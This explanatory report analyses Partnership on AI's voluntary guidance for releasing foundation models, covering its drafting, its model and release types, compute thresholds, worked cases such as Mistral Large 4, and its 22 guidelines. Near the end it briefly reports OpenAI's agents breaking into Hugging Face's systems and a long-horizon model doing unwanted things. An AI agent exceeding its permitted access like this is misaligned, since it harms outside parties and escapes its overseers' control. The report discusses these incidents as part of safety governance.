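# Partnership on AI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment

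## What the guidance is and how it was written

The Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that train large, general-purpose AI models and let others use them. Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit, released it for public comment in London on 24 October 2023, eight days before the first international summit on AI safety opened in Britain. It is mainly a website where an organisation states how capable its model is and how it plans to release it. PAI distinguishes three model types (for short, Specialized, Advanced and Frontier) and four release types (Open, Restricted, Closed and Research), and the website returns the guidelines for the chosen combination. The 22 guidelines range from looking for new risks early in development to disclosing severe effects on the labour market. Only a Frontier model on Restricted release is subject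 to all 22. Most guidelines come with baseline practices, which are PAI's suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016, according to *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's timeline of its first ten years. PAI is a charity under US tax law, and by July 2026 its partners included more than 150 companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups in over 20 countries, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). Its first multi-year grants came from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, and companies still contribute alongside philanthropic funders.

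Companies that train foundation models help fund Partnership on AI (PAI), which advises them on how to release those models. PAI's *Transparency and Governance* addresses this arrangement. It says that PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, that its main corporate funding is general support that donors cannot tie to a particular programme, and that directors do not decide what a project concludes. These rules do not determine who sits in a drafting group, and company staff were the majority in the group that drafted this guidance.

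### Terms

In 2023, PAI defined a *foundation model* as any model that has generally applicable functions and is designed for use across many contexts. Developers train the current generation on very large datasets, using a great deal of computing power, and the models can serve as the base for many applications. The guidance covers a chatbot through which the developer itself offers the model, but not applications that third parties build on the model. PAI reworded the definition in a November 2024 checklist, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024). The new wording emphasizes that a foundation model is a large base model that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. PAI also noted that companies were increasingly building such models into operating systems and services as assistants or "agents", which would in time carry out complex tasks across several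 applications.

A *provider* is an organisation that trains a foundation model that others may build on. In 2023 PAI distinguished providers from suppliers of computing hardware, cloud services and data, from application developers, and from consumers and affected users. With a medical system, for example, the doctor is the consumer and the patient is the affected user. Under PAI's 2024 definition, a provider both trains a model and distributes components of it, such as its weights. Read strictly, this excludes a company that keeps its model to itself, yet in the same month PAI published a checklist for models without a public release, so the 2023 definition is safer to use.

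*Weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to an input. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, usually by *fine-tuning*, a further and much shorter round of training on new examples. A hospital's contractor might fine-tune a general model on medical text, but someone else might use fine-tuning to undo the provider's safety training. PAI suggests that providers test for this before an open release.

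With an *API* (application programming interface), the customer's software sends a request to the provider's servers and receives the model's answer, while the weights stay on those servers. The provider can then check who its customers are, limit the number of requests, filter content and cut off an account. It can do none of this with weights that people have already downloaded, so what PAI asks of a provider depends heavily on the model's release type.

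An *evaluation* is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour. PAI wants a Frontier provider's internal evaluations to cover fairness, interpretability (how far people can explain what the model does), harmful outputs, novel risks, and unintended but foreseeable uses. In *red teaming*, testers act as attackers and try to bypass the model's safeguards or make it cause harm. For Frontier models, PAI asks for red teaming by both staff and outsiders, and wants the outsiders chosen so that they have a reason to find flaws. A *system card* is a provider's report on how it tested a system, what the tests found and what limits remain. PAI does not define the term, but lists system cards, model cards and datasheets among the formats that providers can follow in their public reporting.

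### Drafting, 2022 to 2023

The project began as "Shared Protocols", with a group that PAI called its Safety Critical AI Steering Committee. The committee first met in 2022, though PAI's accounts of when it started differ slightly. *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, a statement from mid-2023, says the committee formed in December 2022, while *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, a post from April 2023, says it had been meeting for the previous six months. Its members came from Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM and Meta, and from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Alan Turing Institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation.

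Partnership on AI (PAI) wrote in the April post that it was acting because large models were advancing faster than anyone's understanding of their effects, and because experts disagreed on which risks mattered most and what to do about them. PAI started with release because the way a model is released affects how far it spreads and what can go wrong downstream. It also argued that, because nobody yet knew the technology's full effects, voluntary norms and other alternatives to regulation deserved consideration. But that uncertainty can just as well be a reason for binding precautions. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on the steering committee, took a middle position when she endorsed the guidance that October. She wrote that harms already on record urgently needed updated regulation, and that the guidance was useful for models not yet tied to any use that would clearly trigger regulation.

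Drafting formally began at a workshop that IBM hosted on 11 and 12 April 2023. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Generative AI* gives the workshop's title as "Protocols for Responsible Innovation of Large-scale Models". PAI planned it for dozens of experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society. Madhulika Srikumar, PAI's lead for AI safety, then ran further workshops and meetings with a working group through the summer. The basic design was in place by the middle of the year. In its statement on the Shared Protocols, PAI promised a taxonomy of risks, with ways to disclose, measure and mitigate them that would vary with a model's type, capability and form of release. It also welcomed the voluntary commitments that the White House had just obtained from AI companies, and argued that turning them into working safeguards would require more than the companies' own input.

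Partnership on AI (PAI) says more than 40 institutions took part in the process overall, and it names 15 people as members of the working group. Eight worked for companies, one each at Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from research or civil society bodies (the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Centre for the Governance of AI and The Future Society). The other two, including Srikumar, were PAI staff. The group had no member from a trade union, although two of the guidelines concern workers.

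This list shows that people from most of the leading American developers of the day saw the text as it was being drafted, so it would be surprising if the baseline practices included much that their employers thought impossible. It does not show that any of those employers agreed to follow the practices. PAI states in a disclaimer that the guidance should not be read as representing the views of individual contributors or their organisations. An employee's part in drafting a guideline therefore does not commit OpenAI or Meta to it, or prove that the company complies with it.

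PAI's website carries endorsements from ten people, including senior staff at Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Google and the BBC. All ten hold or have held a role at PAI: six on its board, two on the steering committee and two in the working group. Their praise is evidence that insiders were content with the process, but not much evidence of what outsiders thought of the guidance.

PAI presented the text at its AI Policy Forum in London, part of the AI Fringe, a programme of events that ran alongside the government's summit. Partnership on AI (2024) notes in its annual report that Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, attended the summit as a representative of civil society. PAI accepted comments until 15 January 2024, and Partnership on AI (2023) said in the press release that it expected to release an updated version that spring. Anthropic had published its own company framework for severe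 risks in September 2023, a month before the London release, and OpenAI published one in December.

### The risk map

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the 2023 document that accompanies the guidance's website, includes a chart that uses two distinctions to classify the dangers the guidance is meant to address.

One distinction in the guidance is based on where a risk arises. *Model risk* comes from the foundation model itself, and PAI's examples include biases in the training data and weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. *Application risk* comes from what people build with the model or do with it, and includes deliberate misuse and harm from an incorrect output in a finished product. Because the guidance is addressed to model providers, it covers application risk only partly, through duties such as supplying documentation to application developers and providing ways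 to mark synthetic media.

The guidance also separates risks by how much is known about them. *Known risks* are supported by evidence from research or from experience with similar systems. Hallucination (the fluent statement of falsehoods) and hate speech fit that definition, because chatbot users had encountered both many times by 2023. *Speculative risks* are ones nobody has observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly. Elsewhere in the guidance, PAI places "dangerous capabilities" such as persuasion in this category, and a model's help in making a biological weapon would also have fit in 2023. The boundary shifts with events, and PAI noted beside the chart that the picture would change.

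| | What PAI means by it | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Arises from the foundation model itself | Bias in training data; weakness to adversarial attack |
| Application risk | Arises from downstream products and uses | Harm from an incorrect output; malicious use |
| Known risk | Evidence or experience already exists | Hallucination; hate speech |
| Speculative risk | Not yet observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly | Dangerous powers of persuasion; help with a biological weapon |

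The chart has 16 entries, which PAI also sorts into malicious uses, societal risks and others. They include non-consensual imagery, automated surveillance, environmental impacts and the treatment of the workers who label training data, as well as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Srikumar presented this breadth as a merit, a way to connect researchers who worry about different kinds of harm. But the chart has no entry for a model that acts against its developer's instructions, although PAI's criteria for a Frontier model already included self-learning and the ability to take actions in the real world. PAI did warn that the chart was incomplete.

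### Standing

The guidance is not binding. Partnership on AI called it a set of guidelines for "voluntary action" in its press release, and says on its website that the guidance is not intended to replace regulation. McKay similarly described it in *Partnership on AI Releases Initial Guidance for Safe AI Model Deployment*, a report for the AI news site Maginative, as a list of practical steps for companies that were unsure how to release models responsibly.

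PAI presented the guidance as a framework for continuing research and joint action, "not intended as a comprehensive set of instructions for implementation", and hoped that others would write more specific guidance and tools to fit it. A typical baseline practice names a task, such as setting up a process for monitoring a released model, and lets the provider decide how often, by what method and to what standard to do it. Two providers could therefore both claim to have followed the same practice after doing very different amounts of work.

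### Editions

| Date | What PAI published | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | Website and list of 22 guidelines, for public comment | All model and release types |
| 11 July 2024 | *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* | Models whose weights anyone can download |
| 26 November 2024 | Three checklists | Frontier and Restricted; Advanced and Open; Frontier and Closed |

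The public comments changed the direction of the work more than the wording of the guidelines. According to Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the post that announced the checklists, commenters stressed that responsibility extends beyond providers once models are widely available and easy to adapt. PAI responded in July 2024 with a separate report on how the organisations that handle an open model should divide the work. It had already promised this in 2023 as one of its next steps.

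The November checklists came out while the European Union was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Partnership on AI meant them partly as a contribution to that code. The two checklists for Frontier models keep the guidelines with their baseline and recommended practices. For Advanced models on Open release, the guidance instead groups measures by the organisation that should carry them out, as the July report does. Anyone who cites the guidance on open models should therefore give the date of the edition.

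Nothing PAI had published by August 2026 replaces these texts. At the end of July 2026, the latest update on the guidance website was still the one from July 2024, and the sample models still included Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed in February 2024. The last post PAI listed for its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* project was dated 26 November 2024. In it, PAI said it would turn next to AI agents, and it published separate work on them in 2025. Its two new projects of 2026, a public tracker called the Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report on results, track what organisations do about responsible AI in general and do not revise the guidance. PAI has not withdrawn the guidance, which was still among the resources on its home page in August 2026.

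## Classifying a model and its release

A provider uses the guidance by selecting its type of model on Partnership on AI's website, along with how it plans to release the model and whether the release is a major update to an existing model. Nobody reviews these selections, so a provider that picks too low a type gets a shorter list of guidelines.

### Model type

Partnership on AI gives a short set of questions for each model type. A single "yes" is enough for a type to apply.

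| Type and PAI's full name for it | Questions | PAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized ("Specialized Narrow Purpose") | Does the model have a narrow, well-defined domain or task? Are its abilities less useful in other contexts? Is the risk of misuse lower across contexts? | Music generation |
| Advanced ("Advanced Narrow and General Purpose") | Can it produce text, audio or video that people find hard to tell from reality? Could someone misuse it for impersonation, disinformation, or chemical, biological or cyber attacks? Is it useful across many contexts? Does it handle several media? | Text-to-speech, voice impersonation, image and video generation, code generation, scientific models, GPT-4, chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Llama |
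| Frontier ("Paradigm-shifting or Frontier") | Are its capabilities significantly beyond the current state of the art? Do its parameters or computing resources greatly exceed current standards? Is there evidence of self-learning beyond current AI? Does the provider let it execute commands or act directly in the real world? | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

Because one "yes" is enough, many models fit two types. A model that designs proteins fits the Specialized type because its task is narrow, and the Advanced type because someone could misuse it in a biological attack. When a model does not fit a single category, PAI tells providers to choose the type with higher capability. The protein model is therefore classified as Advanced, and its provider gets the longer list.

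This rule leaves very few models in the Specialized type. PAI's only example of that type is music generation, but if listeners cannot tell a generated song from a recording, the model also meets a condition for Advanced, and the provider should choose Advanced despite the example. A model with one narrow task hardly fits PAI's definition of a foundation model, so a provider with a clearly Specialized model might reasonably ask whether the guidance applies at all.

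PAI's website lists GPT-4 as an Advanced model rather than a Frontier one, although many people regarded it as the most capable model on the market when PAI released the guidance in October 2023. The example appears only on the website, but it most likely dates from the original release, since the same list still includes Bard. PAI evidently meant Frontier to cover models more capable than any then on sale, and its one Frontier example does not name a product. A provider that took "frontier" in its everyday sense of the leading current models would have put GPT-4 in that category and received 22 guidelines instead of 19.

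PAI also describes Frontier models as general-purpose. Under that wording, a narrow model stays in the Advanced type no matter how far it outperforms competing models, even if it is a biology model that could do great harm.

### Release type

A release is *Open* if the provider makes the weights public, whether or not it also publishes code and training data, charges for a licence or hosts the model. In a *Restricted* release, people use the model through a controlled API, a cloud platform or the provider's own interface, and never possess it. A *Closed* model is available only to the provider's staff and a limited number of outside testers. *Research* covers releases that share knowledge, such as demonstrations, published components and fine-tuned versions of existing models. It also covers models that would need significant further work before commercial use, or that are less capable and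 robust than commercial equivalents. PAI excludes small individual projects.

Open, Restricted and Closed describe who can access the model, while Research mostly describes why the provider is releasing it. If a university laboratory posts a model's weights alongside a paper, the release is both Open and Research, and PAI has no rule for choosing between release types. The choice affects how many guidelines apply. An Advanced model gets 19 as an Open release and 10 as a Research release. For a Frontier model, PAI offers 13 guidelines for a Research release but no list for an Open release, and instead advises providers to begin with restricted access. A company could avoid that advice by classifying the release of its weights as Research.

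Two of PAI's practices for an Advanced model on Research release make most sense when other people hold the weights. The baseline practices include testing whether further fine-tuning could undo the safety measures, and the recommended practices include a research licence that prohibits harmful applications. PAI also describes research releases as made "in a restricted manner", which a strict reader could still take to rule out weights that anyone can download.

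*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) had already set out a finer classification, with six levels of access based on how developers released generative models between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download.

| Solaiman's level | What people outside the developer get | Nearest release type |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access; they may not know the model exists | Closed |
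| Gradual or staged | More access over time | None |
| Hosted | Simple use through the developer's interface | Restricted |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries through the developer's servers, sometimes fine-tuning | Restricted |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Open |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data | Open |

PAI's types are simpler to apply, but they omit some useful distinctions. PAI counts a release as Open whether it includes the training data or only the weights, although researchers need the data to look for the source of a bias and can do little more than measure it with the weights alone. Solaiman also treats vetting users as a separate decision, because a developer can vet people who download a model as well as people who use it through an API. Weights that only approved applicants can download have no obvious place in PAI's scheme,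 because an Open release should be public and a Restricted release does not give anyone possession of the model. Solaiman warns that vetting is unreliable for downloads, since recipients can pass the files on.

The guidance has no separate type for staged release, because it is a process over time. PAI tells providers to select the current stage and to come back as their plans progress. Two of Solaiman's cases show how much staged releases can differ. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied the risks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A provider in Stability AI's position that had followed PAI's instruction would have been working through the Restricted list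 when it needed the Open one. Any provider that plans to publish weights would do better to read both lists at the start, because some of the practices for an open release are tests to run before the weights go out.

Solaiman and PAI also differ on closed models. Solaiman argues that each step towards openness makes a model easier to audit but harder to control, and warns that keeping models closed concentrates power in the few companies able to build them. For every model type, PAI gives Closed models the shortest list of guidelines.

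### Significant updates

The last choice on the website concerns updates. Partnership on AI treats an update as significant if it drastically enhances the model's architecture, knowledge, modalities or capabilities, poses new risks that need evaluation, or meaningfully widens the model's possible uses, good or bad. PAI's examples are adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases.

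A provider that selects this option sees a short paragraph advising it to revisit the guidelines "as appropriate", but the list of guidelines does not change. PAI does not say which practices to repeat, so the advice is more a reminder than a requirement. To plausibly claim to have followed it, a provider would at least need to repeat the evaluations and red teaming for whatever has changed and update the public documentation to match.

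An update can also change the model's type, though PAI does not mention this at this step. Suppose a company connects its customer-service chatbot to a live database of orders. That is a significant update of an Advanced model. If the company then lets the chatbot issue refunds, the model is acting in the real world. That is one of the conditions for Frontier, so the company should go back to the first step.

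Gradual change is harder to handle because PAI has no rule for adding up small updates. A provider might improve a model through twenty updates, none of them drastic. One solution is to compare each version with the last one the provider fully evaluated, rather than with the previous one. Another gap concerns Frontier models whose competitors have caught up. Such a model is no longer ahead of the state of the art, but it can still do everything it could do before, and PAI does not say whether its provider may now treat it as Advanced.

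### How many guidelines each combination receives

The table shows how many guidelines the website displayed for each combination in July 2026. The number in brackets is how many of those guidelines include at least one baseline practice. The rest contain only recommended practices.

| | Open | Restricted | Closed | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 10 (9) | 11 (10) | 5 (3) | 8 (4) |
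| Advanced | 19 (18) | 19 (18) | 5 (5) | 10 (8) |
| Frontier | No list | 22 (22) | 8 (8) | 13 (13) |

According to Partnership on AI (PAI), the guidelines are "more extensive for more capable models and more available release types". The part about capability holds up well, because wherever PAI provides a list of guidelines, a more capable model never gets a shorter one. Only Specialized and Advanced models on Closed release have lists of equal length.

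The number of guidelines only partly tracks how available a release is. For every model type, a Research release gets more guidelines than a Closed one, and a Restricted release gets more than a Research one. Open releases are the most available, but they never get more guidelines than Restricted ones. Closed releases get few guidelines even for Frontier models, which their developers may be using heavily in their own work.

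One guideline, on third-party inspection, gets weaker where it should get stricter. It suggests that providers be transparent enough about models and datasets for academics and civil society to audit them. On Restricted release, this is a baseline practice for a Specialized model but only a recommended practice for an Advanced one. For Frontier models, it is a baseline practice again. Read literally, the guidance makes openness to independent auditors part of the minimum for a music generator but not for GPT-4.

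The difference is partly defensible because providers of Advanced models have a separate guideline on external evaluation before release, which Specialized models lack. Its baseline practices include giving outside researchers controlled access and consulting independent auditors. But inviting researchers is not the same as letting academics and civil society groups examine a model on their own initiative. PAI does not explain the difference, and it may just be a drafting slip, since the lists contain others. For Advanced models on Research release, for example, the guidance lists review by a cross-disciplinary team as a baseline practice, then again as a recommended practice for sensitive uses only.

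These counts are a poor measure of how strict the guidance is. Specialized and Advanced models each get five guidelines on Closed release, but if each bullet point counts as one practice, the Specialized list has nine baseline practices and the Advanced list has 14. The wording on security also differs. PAI suggests that the provider of a Specialized model match its protection to the model's "low generalized risk", while the provider of an Advanced model should apply comprehensive standards from the start of development.

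Advanced models get the same 19 guidelines for Open and Restricted release, and almost the same number of baseline practices (47 and 48), but the work differs. A Restricted provider relies largely on controlling access, which an Open provider cannot do. The Open provider instead publishes a licence that prohibits harmful uses, tests whether fine-tuning could undo its safety measures, and builds in safety features that users cannot easily remove. Building in such features may be harder than everything on the Restricted provider's list of safeguards, although it takes up only one bullet point. PAI provides no guidelines for Open release of Frontier models and advises providers against it for now.

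### The Frontier test

The choice between Advanced and Frontier determines whether a provider should write a pre-systems card, disclose severe labour-market risks and develop the model in cautious steps. Three of PAI's four questions for this choice compare the model with "current" AI. To answer them, a provider has to know what the best models can do and judge whether its own is significantly better. PAI does not say how much better counts as significant, or whether to compare the model with all others or only with similar ones.

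A relative test has the advantage of not going out of date, whereas a fixed description of a frontier model from 2023 would now cover many ordinary products. But progress often comes in small steps, and a company could lead the field for years without any single model being significantly ahead of the one before it. The test is also hard to apply in time, because PAI wants the pre-systems card before research begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A provider that waits for test results before choosing a type will find out too late that it should have written the card.

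The remaining question, whether the provider lets the model execute commands or act in the real world, is about the product and involves no comparison. A modest model with permission to send emails therefore meets a condition that a far more capable model fails if it only answers questions. This condition may have covered only a few unusual systems in 2023, but by 2026 it covers most leading models. ChatGPT and Claude, both on PAI's list of Advanced models, can now run code and operate websites for their users. If one "yes" is enough, they are Frontier models, and so are many weaker models with similar tools.

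PAI changed the wording in its November 2024 checklists. Under the checklist for Frontier models on Restricted release, a model "could be considered" Frontier if it meets "at least some of these criteria". PAI also added the term "agentic AI" to that checklist's condition about real-world actions. It is unclear whether "some" can mean one. If it means at least two, a routine chatbot with a few tools would be Advanced again. The website still has the old wording, so a provider can get different answers from the two texts. PAI gives no figure for computing power in either text.

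### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have preferred numerical thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. They measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Six days after PAI released the guidance, President Biden signed an executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two other thresholds are now law.

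The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

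The best argument for a compute threshold is that a provider can tell before training starts whether a model will exceed it, and can prepare, because it knows how many chips it will use and for how long. Outsiders can make a rough estimate, and two people with the same information should get the same answer. Neither is true of a phrase like "significantly more advanced". Compute is also a fair guide to capability across large differences in scale, since developers have mostly built stronger models by using more compute to train them.

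It is a poor guide when the differences are smaller. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compared open models using an index of general ability run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model with 320 billion parameters, scored 42, while Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion, scored 38. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses far fewer of its parameters at each step (18 billion against about 50 billion), so it needs less computing power for each word it processes. Parameter counts are not the same as training compute, which also depends on how much text the developer used, but the comparison shows that size and ability are only loosely connected among models of the same year.

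A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. As chips get cheaper, more developers exceed it, and as training methods improve, models below it can develop dangerous abilities. A narrow model may never come near the threshold, which is why the American order had a separate one for biology. PAI's questions handle these cases better, because a small model that could help with a biological attack is classified as Advanced regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

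PAI says it chose its approach to avoid "solely equating model size or generality with risk". That is a good reason not to rely on size alone, but it doesn't explain why PAI's existing question about parameters and compute has no numerical threshold. PAI could follow the EU's approach, in which a number creates a presumption that a judgement about capability can override in either direction. This would improve a tool that companies apply to themselves, because an outsider could check at least part of the answer.

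The EU's underlying definition is also relative. Under the AI Act, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas PAI looks for a significant advance on the leading model. PAI could therefore classify GPT-4 as Advanced at a time when others were trying to match it.

### Example: a voice-cloning model with open weights

Suppose a small company trains a model that can copy a person's voice from a short recording, and publishes the weights. The model is Advanced, even though the company would answer "yes" to the question about a narrow task, which points to Specialized. It produces audio that people may take for a real person, and someone could use it for impersonation. Either of these is enough to make it Advanced, and the rule for doubtful cases is to choose the higher type. PAI also includes "voice impersonation" in its list of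 Advanced examples. The model is not Frontier because it is not general-purpose.

With public weights, the model is classified as Advanced and Open, a combination that has 19 guidelines. If the company had answered one question wrongly and stopped at Specialized, it would have received ten. The nine it would have missed include external evaluation, red teaming, incident reporting and the disclosure of synthetic content. The disclosure guideline is the most important for this model because it most directly concerns voice fraud. Under it, the company provides ways to mark generated speech, with both an audible notice and a signal embedded in the file.

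The release type also matters. If the company kept the weights and sold access through an API, it would still have 19 guidelines, but it could check customers' identities and cut off anyone who misused the service. If it called the release Research, it would have ten guidelines. External evaluation would no longer be among them, and every safeguard against misuse would be only a recommended practice.

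A real product close to this case is Voxtral TTS, which Mistral, a French AI company, describes as a "frontier, open-weights text-to-speech model". Text-to-speech is on PAI's Advanced list, so marketing the model as "frontier" does not change its classification.

### Example: Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is a harder case, because both its model type and its release type are debatable. Mistral put a preview on its API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Companies may modify the model and use it commercially, but need a separate licence to offer it to others as a service. That requirement does not affect the release type, since PAI allows for commercial licences. The release was Restricted for 23 days and has been Open since.

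The model is at least Advanced. It handles text and images, works across many fields and, as Mistral acknowledges, could make real cyber attacks easier. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyber attacks, but this does not lower its type, because PAI asks what could happen if someone misused the model.

Most of the evidence is against classifying Mistral's preview as Frontier. Tom's Hardware counted at least five Chinese open models ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's general index. One of them, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the trillion in Mistral's model does not greatly exceed current standards. The preview got the highest score of any model, 81.7 per cent, on one test of finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. However, it led the next open model by only about three points, and two of the strongest closed models scored close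 to zero after declining some of the tasks. On another cyber test, the preview scored just 16 per cent.

By contrast, the question about real-world actions favors classifying Large 4 as Frontier. Mistral advertises the model for "agentic workflows", according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, and offers the preview through its platform, Mistral Studio. By May 2026 Mistral had added connectors to Studio that let applications call outside tools, with controls for human approval. If those connectors work with Large 4, Mistral is giving the model a way to take real-world actions, which is enough to make it Frontier under the website's wording.

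| | If Advanced | If Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October: preview through an API (Restricted) | 19 guidelines | 22 guidelines |
| 29 October: public weights (Open) | 19 guidelines on the website; a different set of measures in the 2024 checklist | No list; advice to begin with staged or restricted access |

The choice of type makes a modest difference for the preview, but for the weights it determines whether PAI gives Mistral a list of practices to follow or advises it to wait. The website's rule favours Frontier, because a doubtful case takes the higher type. PAI's examples favour Advanced, because it would be odd to put a model that trails several open competitors in a higher class than GPT-4 was in when it led the market. A cautious provider would choose Frontier, but one that wanted to publish its weights could reasonably argue for Advanced.

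The question is also flawed because it covers only what the provider enables through its own interfaces and applications. If Mistral had published only the weights and offered no platform of its own, the answer would have been "no", even though anyone who downloaded the model could have connected it to any tools they liked.

Even as a Frontier provider, Mistral could claim to have followed some of PAI's advice. During the preview it was testing the model with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities, according to The Tribune, which is a form of staged release. But before those tests were complete, it had promised to release the weights by the end of October, so it is unclear whether a bad result would have stopped the release. PAI wants providers to establish confidence in their risk management first, but does not say how long that should take or what would count as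 evidence.

A compute threshold would give a clearer answer, though not necessarily a better one. The Tribune reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a rough but reasonable assumption for that generation, the cluster would reach the EU's threshold in about a month and California's in about ten months. A training run of several months would exceed the EU's threshold but probably not California's. As news.at notes, Mistral's documents do not state how the model is classified under the AI Act. The classification matters because the Act's exemptions for freely licensed models do not apply to models with systemic risk.

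## The twenty-two guidelines for a frontier model offered through an API

If Mistral's preview counts as a Frontier model, Mistral faces the longest list of guidelines that Partnership on AI (PAI) publishes. Frontier models on Restricted release have five guidelines for research and development, six for before deployment, four for after it, and seven on societal impact that apply throughout the model's life. PAI does not number the guidelines, but one of them refers to "guidance 19", which, counting from the top, is the guideline on feedback.

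| No. | Guideline | Main baseline practice |
|---|---|---|
| | **Research and development** | |
| 1 | Scan for novel or emerging risks | Run evaluations and experiments to find signs of new risks, and estimate their likelihood and impact |
| 2 | Practise responsible iteration | Start small, test at each step, and try a limited release before a full one |
| 3 | Assess security vulnerabilities | Apply comprehensive cybersecurity standards from the start, and test for ways to steal or manipulate the model |
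| 4 | Produce a pre-systems card | Write down plans for data, testing and safety before research begins |
| 5 | Establish risk management structures | Set up oversight that defines, among other things, when not to release a model |
| | **Before deployment** | |
| 6 | Evaluate the model internally | Have a cross-disciplinary team test the model, and adapt release plans to the results |
| 7 | Arrange external evaluations | Give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time |
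| 8 | Undertake red teaming and share findings | Have staff and independent experts attack the model throughout development |
| 9 | Report impacts and a "key ingredient list" | Publish the main facts about how the provider made and tested the model |
| 10 | Document downstream use | Tell application developers about suitable uses, limits and ways to reduce risk |
| 11 | Restrict unsafe uses | Verify customers, limit and filter requests, and publish terms of use |
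| | **After deployment** | |
| 12 | Monitor deployed systems | Watch performance, fairness, misuse and unintended uses |
| 13 | Implement incident reporting | Open channels for reports, and notify regulators and partners of critical incidents |
| 14 | Establish decommissioning policies | Set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a model |
| 15 | Develop transparency reporting standards | Take part in joint work on how to report usage and policy violations |
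| | **Societal impact** | |
| 16 | Support third-party inspection | Be open enough about models and data for academics and civil society to audit them |
| 17 | Source labour responsibly | Pay data workers above the local living wage |
| 18 | Conduct human rights due diligence | Assess effects on human rights before deployment |
| 19 | Enable feedback | Give application developers, consumers and other direct users a clear channel |
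| 20 | Measure environmental impacts | Measure and report costs such as energy use and carbon emissions |
| 21 | Disclose synthetic content | Provide visible or audible notices and embedded signals for synthetic media |
| 22 | Disclose severe labour market risks | Set a threshold for severity, assess the risks and share the findings |

The practice on wages is the most precise in the table. An auditor could check whether a provider meets it by comparing a contractor's payroll with the local living wage. Most other practices are worded much more loosely, with terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficient".

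### Responsible iteration

To follow guideline 2, a provider first forecasts what its model will be able to do. It then trains a smaller version, tests it through evaluations and red teaming, deals with the risks it finds and updates the forecast as it scales up. Partnership on AI calls this internal iteration. In external iteration, the provider puts the model into a limited, experimental setting and studies the effects before considering full deployment.

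Dated forecasts filed with each version's test results would show whether a provider had worked this way and whether unexpected results had changed its plans. But PAI only recommends documenting each iteration, so a provider can meet the minimum and have little evidence of it. The provider also chooses the size of the first version, the size of each step and the results that would delay the next one. PAI describes the whole approach as "emerging and less-explored".

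Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, included a firmer version in a risk-management profile, a draft of which PAI cites as a resource on security. The profile has nine minimum practices, and the first is to go through all nine again at every decision on whether to proceed with a major stage or investment (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*). A provider that did this would at least have fixed points at which someone had to decide whether to continue.

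OpenAI used small runs in this way in August 2026. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's developer framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives these as the two reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Under PAI's guideline, smaller runs routinely come first, whereas OpenAI delayed this large run for them after an incident.

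The best argument for external iteration is that people using a model find failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which the company gave to a limited number of its own staff. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The model's persistence made it useful on hard problems, but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted.

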